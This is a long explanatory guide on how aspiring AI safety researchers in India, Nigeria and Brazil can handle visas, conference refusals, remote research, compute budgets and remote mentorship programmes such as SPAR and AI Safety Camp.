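Canada has a few serious safety employers, mostly in Montreal, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, a research institute, and LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI systems. Employers can hire from abroad through the Global Talent Stream, which is unrelated to Britain's Global Talent visa. The government aims to check the job offer within ten working days and process the work permit within two more weeks, but it often misses these targets. Researchers can also apply for permanent residence without an employer, through a points system that favours youth, degrees, work experience and good English or French.

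Canadian permanent residence would also make Kavya eligible for Anthropic's fellowship. This is a roundabout way to get into a short programme, but she would remain eligible for every later cohort. A public university in Canada can host a foreign researcher for up to 120 days without a work permit, although most people still need a visa to enter.

Germany's main attraction is the EU Blue Card, for graduates with a job offer. In 2026 the minimum salary is €50,700, or about €45,900 for recent graduates and for many technical jobs. The fees come to a few hundred euros, and there is no upfront health surcharge because health insurance is deducted from monthly pay. Blue Card holders can get permanent residence after 27 months, or 21 if they speak reasonable German, and their partners can work immediately. Tübingen has safety research groups at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and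 the ELLIS Institute. Germany has far fewer safety research jobs than London, but a researcher who gets one will pay much less in immigration fees and can settle years earlier.

France gives researchers a "talent" permit for up to four years if a recognised institution signs a hosting agreement, and their partners can work too. Paris has several small safety organisations, including the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA and SaferAI. Few of the researchers in Germany and France whom Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed called immigration a serious obstacle. Language may be a bigger obstacle, because most technical research is in English but landlords and tax offices use the local language.

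### Visitor visas

People who work from home still need to travel for conferences, interviews and short visits to collaborators. Visitor visas are cheap compared with work visas. Britain charges £135, the 29 European countries of the Schengen area charge €90, and the United States charges $185, before any integrity fee. But as with the J-1, officials have doubts about whether applicants will go home, and the chance of getting a visa depends heavily on where the applicant lives.

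| | Schengen refusals, 2024 | US visitor visa refusals, year to September 2024 | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 15% | About 16% | Needs a visa |
| Nigeria | 46% | About 47% (now barred) | Needs a visa |
| Brazil | No visa needed | About 15% | No visa needed |

The European figures cover applications made in each country, while the American ones cover applications by that country's citizens. Britain refuses about a fifth of visit visa applications, and refuses Nigerians considerably more often than Indians. Larissa needs only a £20 electronic authorisation to visit Britain.

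At these rates, Kavya would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal if she applied for three Schengen visas, and Emeka would have an 84% chance. These figures treat each application as independent, but an official may be more suspicious after seeing an earlier refusal and less suspicious after seeing an earlier trip. The averages also include people with no job and little money, so an engineer with a salary and an invitation to present a paper should do better, but nobody publishes refusal rates for researchers.

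### Refusals at AI conferences since 2018

The best-known cases concern NeurIPS in Canada. Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers in the field, ran a workshop at the 2018 conference in Montreal. About 100 people who had planned to attend couldn't get visas in time. The conference moved to Vancouver in 2019. By early November, at least 15 of a group of 44 people planning to attend that year's workshop had been refused visas. Officials told some of them they were refused because they might not leave Canada at the end of their stay.

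The organisers who supplied these counts heard most from people with problems, and the counts mix refusals with delays. They also cover only one group at one conference. Still, 15 out of 44 is 34%, among people who mostly had invitations and often had funding, so being a genuine researcher with a paper was clearly not enough to avoid visa problems. No similar count exists for AI safety events, but organisers could easily make one by asking everyone who cancels why.

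ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, chose Addis Ababa for 2020, partly because of the visa problems in Canada. The pandemic forced that meeting online, and ICLR did not meet in Africa until 2023, in Kigali. In 2025 NeurIPS added a second official site in Mexico City to its main one in San Diego, citing visas and a shortage of space. European researchers also organised a meeting in Copenhagen, with NeurIPS's endorsement, where people could present papers that the main conference had accepted.

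How much a second site helps depends on the country's own visa rules. As they stand in 2026:

| City | Kavya (India) | Emeka (Nigeria) | Larissa (Brazil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kigali | Visa on arrival | No visa | Visa on arrival |
| Mexico City | Visa in advance | Visa in advance | Electronic visa |
| Copenhagen | Schengen visa | Schengen visa | No visa |
| San Diego | US visa | Barred | US visa |

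Mexico waives its visa for people who have a valid one for the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan or the Schengen area, so the Mexican site was easiest for people who could already go to San Diego or Copenhagen, and harder for those who had just failed to get an American visa. It did help people whose American visa was stuck in processing and who had time to apply for a Mexican one. Kigali was much better for Africans, because Rwanda lets nearly anyone in, but flights there are expensive from most places, including many African cities.

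Remote presentation is the easiest remedy. Since the pandemic, most large conferences have let authors who can't travel upload a video or ask a co-author to present for them. ICML went further for its 2026 conference in Seoul and let authors publish an accepted paper without presenting it in person, so a researcher who is refused a visa can still publish.

A visa refusal can still keep researchers from meeting people who would help their careers. A master's student with a good poster might talk to 30 researchers in an afternoon, one of whom is looking for an assistant, but almost nobody writes to the author of a recorded talk. The loss is probably greatest for newcomers like Kavya and Larissa, who wouldn't otherwise be invited to anything, and smallest for senior people who already have collaborators. Fees also aren't refundable, flights may not be, and applicants will have to disclose the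 refusal on later visa forms. Hiding it is much worse than the refusal itself, since Britain can ban people for ten years for deception.

### Applying for a visit

The most useful precaution is to start the visa process before the conference has accepted the paper. NeurIPS usually tells authors in late September and meets in early December, which leaves about ten weeks. Schengen countries accept applications up to six months before a trip and normally decide within 15 days, but the wait for an appointment can take longer than everything else combined. Kavya could ask for an invitation letter when she submits the paper in May, and get a visa over the summer for a conference she intends to attend anyway. If the conference rejects the paper, she can still go to the workshops.

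A good invitation letter includes the applicant's name and passport number, what they will do at the event, and who is paying for what. Organisers of small safety workshops often send much vaguer letters, and could help a lot by copying a better template. The applicant should add proof of leave from their employer or university, and bank statements covering about six months. A large deposit just before the application looks like borrowed money, so if it came from a grant or a parent, the applicant should include a letter explaining this.

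Earlier trips help a visa application. This is unfair to people who have never been able to travel, but they can build a record by first visiting countries that are easier to enter. The Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly machine-learning meeting that moves around Africa, would give Emeka contacts and passport stamps. Larissa could go to Khipu, a similar meeting in Latin America, and wouldn't need a visa for most of the countries that might host it.

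Until the visa arrives, researchers should only buy tickets they can cancel. If a paper has several authors, they should agree early on a backup presenter with a passport from another country, because conferences sometimes have a deadline for changing the speaker.

After a refusal, the first step is to read the reason. Schengen countries have to give one in writing and allow an appeal, though an appeal will rarely be decided before the conference ends. Britain doesn't normally let visitors appeal, but they can pay and apply again at any time. A new application makes sense if the first one lacked something specific, such as proof of income. If the official didn't believe that Emeka would go back to Lagos, sending the same documents again would probably waste another £135. He would do better to give his talk by video and ask the organisers to introduce him by email to the people he had hoped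 to meet.

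## Choosing research that can be done at a distance

Even after a visa refusal, Kavya can do a lot of safety research in Bengaluru if she picks a project that depends little on what she lacks there: experienced colleagues nearby, a large computing budget and access to what AI companies keep private.

Each stage of a project needs something different from other people:

| Stage | What a researcher needs from others | How hard it is at a distance |
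|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | News of what others are trying and what has already failed | Hard |
| Designing the study | Criticism before weeks of work go into it | Manageable with a regular mentor |
| Running experiments | Access to models and computing, and help with bugs | Easy, though less so for beginners |
| Interpreting results | Somebody who will doubt them | Manageable with a regular mentor |
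| Writing | Comments on drafts | Easy |
| Being heard | Readers, and introductions to employers and collaborators | Easy for readers, hard for introductions |

The last column is a judgement based partly on studies of scientists, engineers and office workers in general. None of those studies covered AI safety researchers.

### Finding a question

Choosing a research question alone is hard because much of the relevant knowledge never gets written down. Kavya could read every paper on a method and still not know that two teams in Berkeley tried her idea last spring and gave up.

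Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams in a single city with teams spread over several. They used 20 million journal articles from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020, and gave each a disruption score:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

For an article, *a* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. An article that made earlier work redundant scores close to 1, and one that developed earlier work scores below zero. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96.

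Among teams in one city, 28% of articles had a positive score, compared with 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart. For patents the figures were 67% and 55%. After Lin and colleagues allowed for differences in team size, field, period and other factors, and compared the same authors in both kinds of team, the gap shrank to 0.9 percentage points for articles (20.4% against 19.5%) and 1.7 points for patents (58.2% against 56.5%). Articles by distant teams also collected more citations on average in their first five years. The remaining gap is too small to justify turning down a good collaborator in another country.

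Who does what within a team matters more to a newcomer. Lin and colleagues collected statements of each author's contribution from 89,575 articles in four journals, and found 21,373 scientists who had worked both ways:

| Task | Share of scientists who did it in same-city teams | In remote teams |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
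| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Junior researchers lost the most. In remote teams, two authors with similar citation counts conceived the research together 33% of the time, but only 23% of the time if one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In same-city teams, the figure was about 34% whatever the citation gap. A beginner who works remotely for a famous researcher may therefore run many experiments but have little say in their purpose. The size of the effect could differ in AI, because the data leave out conference papers, where most machine-learning research appears.

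VoxEU's *Disrupting science* describes a more optimistic study, also involving Frey, in which Chen, Frey and Presidente followed teams that started in one place and then split up. Between 1961 and 2020, a split cut a team's chance of disruptive work by about two percentage points, from an average of 10%. After 2010 the effect reversed, probably because of better remote-work tools, and teams benefited when a member moved to a higher-ranked university. But these people had already worked together in person, while Kavya and a mentor in Berkeley would be starting as strangers.

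Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity* describes an experiment in which Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav put 602 people into random pairs, either in the same room or on video, and asked for creative uses for a product such as a frisbee or bubble wrap. Andrews (2022) reports in *Thinking Inside the Box* that pairs in the same room had 15% to 20% more ideas. People on video spent more time looking at each other and less time looking around, which may have narrowed their thinking. In a second experiment, with 1,490 engineers at a multinational company, pairs who met in person again had about 15% more ideas.

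However, pairs on video were at least as good at picking their best idea. So Kavya could list twenty possible questions alone before a call, then use the call to choose between them. Thinking up uses for a frisbee is very different from spending months on a research question, so the percentages may not carry over. But Brucks and Levav don't expect the gap to close as people get used to the software, according to CORDIS's *Do virtual meetings kill creativity*.

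### Getting feedback

Once the research question is settled, experienced researchers mostly need time to work, while beginners need somebody to catch their mistakes. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) measured how much of this help depends on sitting together, using data on software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Some teams sat together, some were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart, and some had members in other cities. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone became remote, so any benefit of sitting together should have disappeared.

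Before the offices closed, engineers who sat with their team got 1.92 more comments on each program than those on teams split between two buildings. The closure eliminated 1.47 of these, and helpful comments were disproportionately lost. After the company called people back for three days a week, engineers on teams that shared an office became less likely to introduce serious bugs than those on scattered teams, by 1.4 percentage points. This is a large difference, since only 3.5% of programs had such bugs. New and young engineers gained about twice as much as the average. The tradeoff was that senior engineers wrote less code of their own when they sat near their team.

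When a single new hire at another location joined a team that sat together, the original members also gave one another much less feedback, probably because meetings moved online for everyone. This is a better reason than tradition for mentors to want their fellows on site. It also suggests that Kavya should prefer a fully remote team to one where she is the only remote member.

Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran a six-month trial with 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Those born on odd dates could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, and the rest had to come in every day. During the trial, 4.8% of the first group quit, compared with 7.2% of the second. Performance reviews and promotions didn't differ over the next two years, and engineers in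 both groups wrote as much code. But the hybrid workers still saw their colleagues three days a week, which Kavya couldn't do with a team 14,000 km away.

Evidence from her own industry is less encouraging. *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2024) analysed suggestions by more than 48,000 employees of HCL, an Indian IT company. When everybody worked from home, employees submitted as many ideas as before, but the share that clients rated highly fell by about 18 percentage points. When people could come in on some days, the number of ideas fell by 22%, and teams whose members came in at different rates did worst. However, the average employee submitted only one idea in nine years, so their work was far from research. The company also sent everyone home at once, so other effects of the pandemic may have contributed.

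Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Work, Employee Mix, and Performance*, found that agents at a Turkish call centre handled about 9% more calls an hour after the company moved its 3,500 agents to permanent home working. They could concentrate better at home, and customers were no less satisfied. New staff who had some in-person training before working from home went on to work faster, and fewer of them quit, than those who trained entirely online. Answering calls requires little help from colleagues, but a short start in person may well benefit researchers too. This supports Larissa's idea of spending three months with MATS in Berkeley before an extension in São Paulo.

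### Finding collaborators and readers

American universities joined Bitnet, a network for email and file transfer, in different years during the 1980s, which let economists study who benefits from easier communication. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) used papers from seven electrical engineering journals to compare collaboration between pairs of universities, drawn from a set of 270, before and after both had joined. Collaboration rose by about 40% on average. Middle-ranked universities gained the most, by working more with top-ranked ones, especially those nearby.

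Other studies have found benefits beyond co-authorship. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, a discussion paper on Bitnet, reports a substantial rise in patents by inventors with university connections, mainly from new teams. *Communication costs in science* (2024) reports that after universities connected to NSFNET, a later network, their papers got over 10% more citations on average, though the gains were mostly at middle- and top-tier institutions. All three studies cover people who already had a university affiliation, which Kavya doesn't have. She might get more out of her calls to Berkeley if she also had a collaborator at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru whom she could meet every week.

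Remote work seems better at keeping contacts than at creating them. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2021) analysed the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 American employees of Microsoft in the first half of 2020. Some had worked remotely before the pandemic, which helped to separate the effect of remote work from the pandemic's other effects. When the whole company switched to remote work, groups became more closed, with fewer links between them, and people replaced some live conversation with messages. Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether the work suffered. In the survey *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers’ career prospects*, 58% of respondents said the pandemic had made it harder to find collaborators. They reported slightly less harm to existing relationships.

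Short meetings can help researchers form working relationships. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, found that people who attended a series of scientific conferences without earlier collaborators there were more likely to start working with other attendees. Scientists who reviewed American medical research grants on the same panel cited one another more for up to ten years, according to *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*. Meeting online may also work. Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022) describes a study in which scientists whom organisers assigned to the same session were more likely to collaborate later, whether the conference was in person or virtual. If Emeka can't get a visa, he should therefore ask the organisers for a place in a small online discussion as well as a slot for his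 recorded talk.

Distance is much less of a problem for finding readers than for finding collaborators. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 million publications from 2000 to 2022. The coefficient for how strongly distance reduces international co-authorship rose from 0.37 to 0.48 over the period, while the one for citations never exceeded about 0.02. The paper also follows 8,179 scientists who moved abroad once. After the move, they worked mainly with people in their new country, but the pattern of who cited them changed little. Most of the leading countries of origin were rich, and all the scientists had at least five years of research experience, so the result may not hold for a new researcher from Lagos.

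An author's country can affect citations even if distance doesn't. Wu and colleagues found that researchers worldwide preferred to cite American work, and that researchers outside China cited Chinese work less than the study's model predicted. This kind of bias could explain some of the citation gap between Indian and American safety papers.

In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and found that co-authors have been much further apart since 2021. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result, despite the apparent disagreement, because Venturini and colleagues also found that distance mattered more and more in the years before 2021, and Wu and colleagues' data stop in 2022. Citations to preprints fell after 2020, which Venturini and colleagues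 attribute to the loss of chance meetings, but the evidence for this is weak because many other things changed in science during those years.

### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of work. People did well remotely on tasks they could finish alone, such as answering a call, and worse when they had to come up with something new together.

Experience also matters. Trip.com's employees had worked there for 6.4 years on average, while the retailer's engineers had worked there for only 1.4 years before the offices closed. A company that counts only this month's code will see that its senior staff are writing more but miss that its juniors are learning less. Earlier contact varies too. Trip.com's teams met every week, and Chen, Frey and Presidente's teams had once shared a workplace. Emanuel and colleagues add that remote work appears to be harder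 in developing countries, although the Turkish call centre is an exception.

None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to do a whole project together or apart. Most also compare remote work with the same work done in person, but if Kavya can't get to Berkeley, her choice is between a remote project and no project. Even if working from Bengaluru made her a third less productive, she would still do far more safety research with the remote project.

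### What access a project needs

Access to models and computing rules out some projects altogether, however good the researcher's contacts are.

| What the project needs | Example | Feasible from home? |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | Studying the inside of Google's Gemma 3 models with Gemma Scope 2, a free set of tools | Yes |
| A paid interface | Testing whether the newest models refuse harmful requests as reliably in Portuguese as in English | Yes |
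| Large compute | Training models from scratch without dangerous biology texts, to see whether this makes them safer | Only with a grant or partner |
| Unreleased models or confidential data | Testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, as the AI Security Institute does | No, unless the developer grants access |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Researchers can study its internals, retrain it and keep a copy, so nobody can withdraw it halfway through a project. The smallest Gemma 3 models run on a laptop. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a problem that appears only in the most capable systems may not show up in them.

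An API lets researchers send prompts to a company's model and pay for the text that goes in and out. This suits Larissa, who studies what models say rather than how they work inside. She should record the exact model version and date of every test, because companies retire models and change safeguards. She should also check the terms of use and contact the company before sending thousands of harmful requests, or an automatic system may close her account. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered free credits for this kind of work through their researcher programmes.

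In the large-compute example, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the AI Security Institute trained several models of about 7 billion parameters in 2025. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). For 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, that is 6 × 7 billion × 500 billion, or 2.1 × 10²² calculations. A good data-centre chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would take about 14,600 hours. At $2.50 an hour, one model would cost about $36,000, and a fair comparison needs at least two models. Kavya can't pay for that, but she can download the finished models and test them for almost nothing.

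Research that needs a company's internal information is the hardest to do from outside. Outsiders can't see how a model behaved during training, read real users' conversations or, with many models, see the full reasoning behind an answer. A company's defences are also confidential, so Emeka can't study how well Anthropic protects its models from theft from Lagos. But he could look for ways to trick open-source AI agents into leaking passwords, which needs only a computer and a modest API budget. He could also easily work with people in London, since Lagos is never more than an hour ahead. Berkeley is more than 12 hours behind Bengaluru, so either Kavya or her mentor would have to join every call early in the morning or late at night.

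### A budget for one project

Suppose Kavya wants to know whether a lie detector for language models works in Hindi. She would train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise deceptive answers in English, then test it on Hindi answers from the same open-weight model.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs on a cheap rented chip | 50 hours at $0.80 | $40 |
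| Main experiments on a data-centre chip | 200 hours at $2.50 | $500 |
| Labels for 20,000 answers from a paid model | 20 million tokens in at $3 per million, 4 million out at $15 per million | $120 |
| Storage | 3 months at $30 | $90 |
| Failed and repeated runs | Half as much again | $375 |
| **Total** | | **$1,125** |

This is roughly what she saves in a month at the software company. She could cut the cost a lot by using a smaller model, and she should do the pilot before paying for anything else. If the probe doesn't work in English, she will have lost about $40 and can change the question. Two native speakers should check a few hundred of the labels, because a paid model may misjudge Hindi in the same way as the model she is testing.

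India's government rents chips to students, startups and researchers at a subsidised price that has averaged about ₹65 an hour, or less than $1. That would cut the cost of the main experiments to under $200. She might not qualify as an employee with a private project, which is another reason to find a collaborator at an Indian university.

### Limits by country

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell API access in India, Nigeria and Brazil, but not in mainland China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic also refuses to serve companies majority-owned from an unsupported country, wherever they operate. Some of the most sensitive features, particularly for cybersecurity, are open only to approved users, so Emeka should find out which ones he can use before he designs a project around them.

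Researchers in unsupported countries can often use open-weight models instead, though sanctions may also stop a student in Tehran from renting a chip to run them. Licences occasionally exclude people too. Meta's licence for Llama 4 doesn't cover people who live in the European Union. Paying can be a problem even where access is legal. Nigerian banks have at times capped or suspended foreign payments on naira cards, so Emeka may need a dollar account.

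### What AI agents change

AI agents can write code and run experiments with little supervision, so a researcher working alone now needs less engineering help. If her probe crashes at midnight, an agent can probably find the bug before anyone in Berkeley reads her message.

It is unclear how much this helps people outside the hubs. No study seems to compare lone researchers with and without agents, or to check whether agents narrow the gap between researchers in Bengaluru and Berkeley. The studies of remote work are too old to answer this, since Lin and colleagues' data end in 2020 and even Emanuel and colleagues' end in mid-2024, when agents could do much less than they can now.

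Agents probably help most with running experiments, which was already one of the easiest stages to do remotely. This helps someone who has her own research question, but it makes it harder to join a remote team by doing its technical work, because a senior researcher can now give much of that work to an agent. Emanuel and colleagues cite recent evidence that generative AI has already reduced demand for junior staff. Kavya would do better to approach a mentor with a question and a pilot result than with an offer to run experiments. This also makes her Hindi project a good choice, since she can spot a mistranslated lie that a team in Berkeley would miss.

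A beginner working remotely with an AI agent still needs someone to check her work. The agent can produce a convincing chart from a faulty experiment, and on her own she may not notice. If an experienced researcher can give her only an hour a week, she should spend it on the experiment's design and results, and leave the code to the agent.

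## Joining remote programmes and being employed from another country

Kavya still has to find an experienced researcher who will give her an hour a week. Remote programmes match beginners with mentors online. Participants don't need a visa, and most can keep their jobs. The largest programme is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which the nonprofit Kairos runs twice a year.

### How SPAR works

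People apply to particular projects in SPAR. Each mentor proposes a three-month project, writes the application questions and chooses which applicants to accept, if any. SPAR normally accepts mentors who have at least the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS fellow.

Applications for SPAR's spring 2026 round closed on 14 January, and the research ran from 16 February to 16 May, according to its *Research program for AI risks*. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, and mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week supervising them. SPAR asks for regular written reports to keep projects moving. At the end, teams present posters and short talks at an online demo day, which includes a careers fair attended by employers and programmes such as METR and MATS. Many mentors and mentees continue working together afterwards.

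SPAR grew from 46 projects in spring 2025 to about 80 that autumn and more than 130 in spring 2026, and says it didn't lower its bar for mentors to do so. The spring 2026 round had about 58 projects on alignment, testing and control, 45 on policy, 21 on security and 18 on interpretability, with some counted in more than one category. Mentors came from Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, RAND and Mila, among others. Some took part in a personal capacity, so having a mentor from DeepMind doesn't mean that DeepMind is interested in hiring the mentee.

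SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Keener people probably send more applications, which would explain part of the difference, but extra applications should still help because each mentor decides separately. Projects drew between five and 249 applicants, so Kavya should include a few mentors she has never heard of. Some mentors want unusual skills, including fluency in several languages, which suits her Hindi project and Larissa's work on Portuguese.

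The odds of getting in have probably got worse since then. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to take well over 500 mentees. If each application came from a different person, perhaps one in ten applicants got in. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications were weak, so a good applicant's chances may have fallen less.

Mentees don't get a stipend, although Kairos was considering one in 2026. A project can get up to $30,000 for computing and other research costs, which would cover Kavya's $1,125 experiment. The main commitment is time, since a mentee who works 20 hours a week for 13 weeks puts in 260 hours, or six and a half weeks of full-time work. Emeka, who has a job and a young daughter, would have to look for a security project that needs only five hours a week.

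### What SPAR's mentees do next

Kairos (2026) counted about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff checked each match by hand. Kairos calls the estimate conservative. It covers all of Kairos' programmes, including one for people who run university groups, with no separate figure for SPAR. Kairos' *Head of SPAR*, a 2026 job advertisement, puts the total number of people trained at over 1,000. Roughly 8% of them had therefore taken such jobs, though many of the rest had only just finished or were still students.

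Kairos believes that it caused a large fraction of these moves, because many of the 80 had dealt with no other programme and because of surveys taken before and after the programme. This evidence is reasonable but not strong, since anyone who applies to SPAR is already looking for a way into the field, and some would have found another. Kairos could get a much better estimate by recording which applicants narrowly missed out and running the same search on them two years later, because mentors on popular projects turn away people who are nearly as good as those they accept.

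For people outside the hubs, the missing data on location matters more. Kairos reports that 309 mentees in 55 countries took part in autumn 2025, but not what happened to them by country. AI Safety Camp and EleutherAI, which run the closest equivalents, don't publish results by country either. None of the three reports how many participants found safety work without moving. Most of the 80 could have already lived in Berkeley or Boston, or moved there. Asking participants which city they lived in when they applied and which city they work in now would show how many stayed where they were. Kairos could easily record both answers in Talent Commons, the shared database of programme participants and job applicants it is building.

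Kairos combines remote work with short in-person workshops, which it has concluded are the best way it knows to get people who already understand the field to switch to it full-time. It expected to run six workshops between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each.

### AI Safety Camp, EleutherAI and Apart Research

AI Safety Camp also takes three months, but people work in teams under a project lead. Its *11th edition* offered 27 projects between January and April 2026. Everyone works 10 hours a week and joins a weekly meeting. The projects range from studying how language models work internally to campaigning for a treaty to pause AI development, so applicants should check that they agree with a project's aim before applying.

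AI Safety Camp calculated that $40,000 in donations, plus some savings, would pay for 25 projects. Stipends of $1,000 for team members and $1,500 for leads would have cost another $230,000, so the camp offers them only when donors fund them. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen was raising money in early 2026 for the next round, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Anyone planning to apply next year may want to check that the camp is still running.

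AI Safety Camp has the best evaluation of the programmes covered here, although the camp commissioned it. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research looked up 101 participants from three online editions. Excluding papers from camp projects, 21 of them had published on AI since the camp but not before it. Some of the 21 already had research experience. Excluding them left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

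Arb Research also surveyed past participants. Four of the 24 who replied (17%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. About 90% didn't reply, and if the camp wasn't pivotal for any of them, the figure falls to under 2%. The camp could therefore report a success rate of 17%, 8% or under 2%, depending on how it counted. Kairos's 8% isn't comparable with Arb Research's 8%, because Kairos counted everyone who got a job, while Arb Research tried to exclude people who would have succeeded without the camp.

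Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp costs roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, which is cheap compared with a year's salary. A participant in the 2021/22 camp commented under the organisers' post *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they had learned a lot but got less from it than from MATS, which is full-time and in person.

EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* is shorter and more varied. It lasts five weeks and is entirely online. Projects take between 6 and 30 hours a week, usually in small teams, and EleutherAI chooses people by what they could contribute. Only some of the projects concern safety, while others are about astronomy or synthetic singing. One 2026 team continued work from SPAR's spring round on a more efficient way to choose prompts that reduce bad behaviour when a model is trained, and got a paper into a NeurIPS workshop. Joining a second remote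 programme like this is a good way to finish work that three months wasn't enough for.

Apart Research's hackathons are the easiest to try, because they take only a weekend. Teams write a short report, and promising teams may be invited to develop theirs further. Mentors don't have time to get to know participants, but teammates who have never met can find out whether they work well together.

| Programme | Time | Who chooses participants | Money | Reported results |
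|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Mentors | No stipend, up to $30,000 per project for costs | Papers at ICML and NeurIPS, and some of Kairos's 80 or so hires |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, 10 hours a week | Project leads | Stipends only if donors pay | $1.4 million in later grants to projects, and 8 of 101 people plausibly changed career |
| EleutherAI | 5 weeks, 6–30 hours a week | Chosen by ability to contribute | No stipend announced | Three workshop papers from 2026, and a 2025 participant who went on to MATS |
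| Apart Research | A weekend | Open to most people | Prizes | Short reports, some of which become papers |

Kavya's best choice is probably SPAR, because a single mentor would see her work every week and could later recommend her. If she doesn't get in, a hackathon report would strengthen her next application.

### Four ways to be paid from abroad

A few safety organisations will pay people almost anywhere. Epoch AI has advertised a research job open to applicants worldwide, and Kairos has offered $25 to $45 an hour for operations work from any country, in a role called *SPAR Part-Time Contractor*. At $25 an hour, 20 hours a week would bring Kavya about $2,170 a month before tax, close to what she now takes home from a full-time job. The work wouldn't be research, but she would meet a lot of mentors.

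Larger employers sometimes have an office nearby. Google DeepMind has researchers in Bengaluru, and Anthropic opened an office there in early 2026, though probably few of the jobs there are in safety. Such a job could still be a good move for Kavya, because it might later let her transfer to the United States on an L-1 visa.

How an organisation pays someone abroad affects them almost as much as how much it pays:

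| Arrangement | Tax | Benefits | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The researcher files and pays | None, unless negotiated | Low, often a few weeks' notice |
| Employer of record | Deducted from pay | At least the local legal minimum | Local employment law applies, but the job depends on the client |
| Local office | Deducted from pay | Usually the same as for colleagues there | Usually the best of the four |
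| Grant | The researcher files and usually pays | None | Good until the money runs out |

An employer of record is a company that legally employs someone in their own country on behalf of an organisation that has no office there. It runs the payroll and typically charges several hundred dollars a month. At $600 a month, the fee adds 18% to the cost of a $40,000 salary, before local contributions. A small nonprofit may therefore prefer to hire the person as a contractor. But if the contractor works fixed hours under a manager and has no other clients, the authorities may decide that they are an employee and ask the organisation for unpaid contributions.

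Kavya should think about visas here too, because contractors and grantees have no employer to write a letter confirming their leave. They can submit a contract, a grant letter and tax returns instead, but these may be less convincing.

Remote jobs can also involve a lot of travel. Kairos is remote-first and pays generalists $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the Bay Area. Its staff meet for retreats three times a year, and when it advertised for a head of SPAR, it expected a few trips a year, mostly within the United States. Emeka can't get an American visitor visa, so he would need to ask whether missing these trips would rule him out.

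### Why AI companies restrict remote work from abroad

AI companies rarely explain their location rules in detail, but the main reasons are fairly clear. Their staff may handle unreleased models, private code or users' data, which are easier to protect in a guarded office than in an employee's home abroad. Some technology is subject to export controls, so giving a colleague access from another country can require a licence. Hiring even one person abroad can also make a company liable for payroll taxes there, and sometimes for tax on its profits. Managers also want new staff close to people who can help them, and the studies of remote engineers give some support for this.

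These concerns apply much less to a nonprofit that works only with public models. They are strongest in Emeka's field, because someone who protects a model from theft needs access to the systems that an AI company is most reluctant to open to people working from abroad. He has a better chance of remote work testing open-source software or advising smaller organisations that can't afford a security team.

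### How many hours overlap

Suppose Kavya works from 10am to 6pm in January, and her mentor or employer works from 9am to 5pm:

| Mentor's city | Mentor's day in Bengaluru time | Overlap with Kavya's day | Overlap if she is available until 10pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 2:30pm–10:30pm | 3.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| New York | 7:30pm–3:30am | None | 2.5 hours |
| Berkeley | 10:30pm–6:30am | None | None |

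In summer, the mentor's day starts an hour earlier in Bengaluru time, so Kavya would gain an hour of overlap with London. If she stayed available until 10pm, she would also gain an hour with New York and half an hour with Berkeley. Kairos prefers people who can attend meetings during the working day on the American east coast, which from Bengaluru means giving up most evenings. Working in the evening may be fine for one call a week but miserable in a permanent job.

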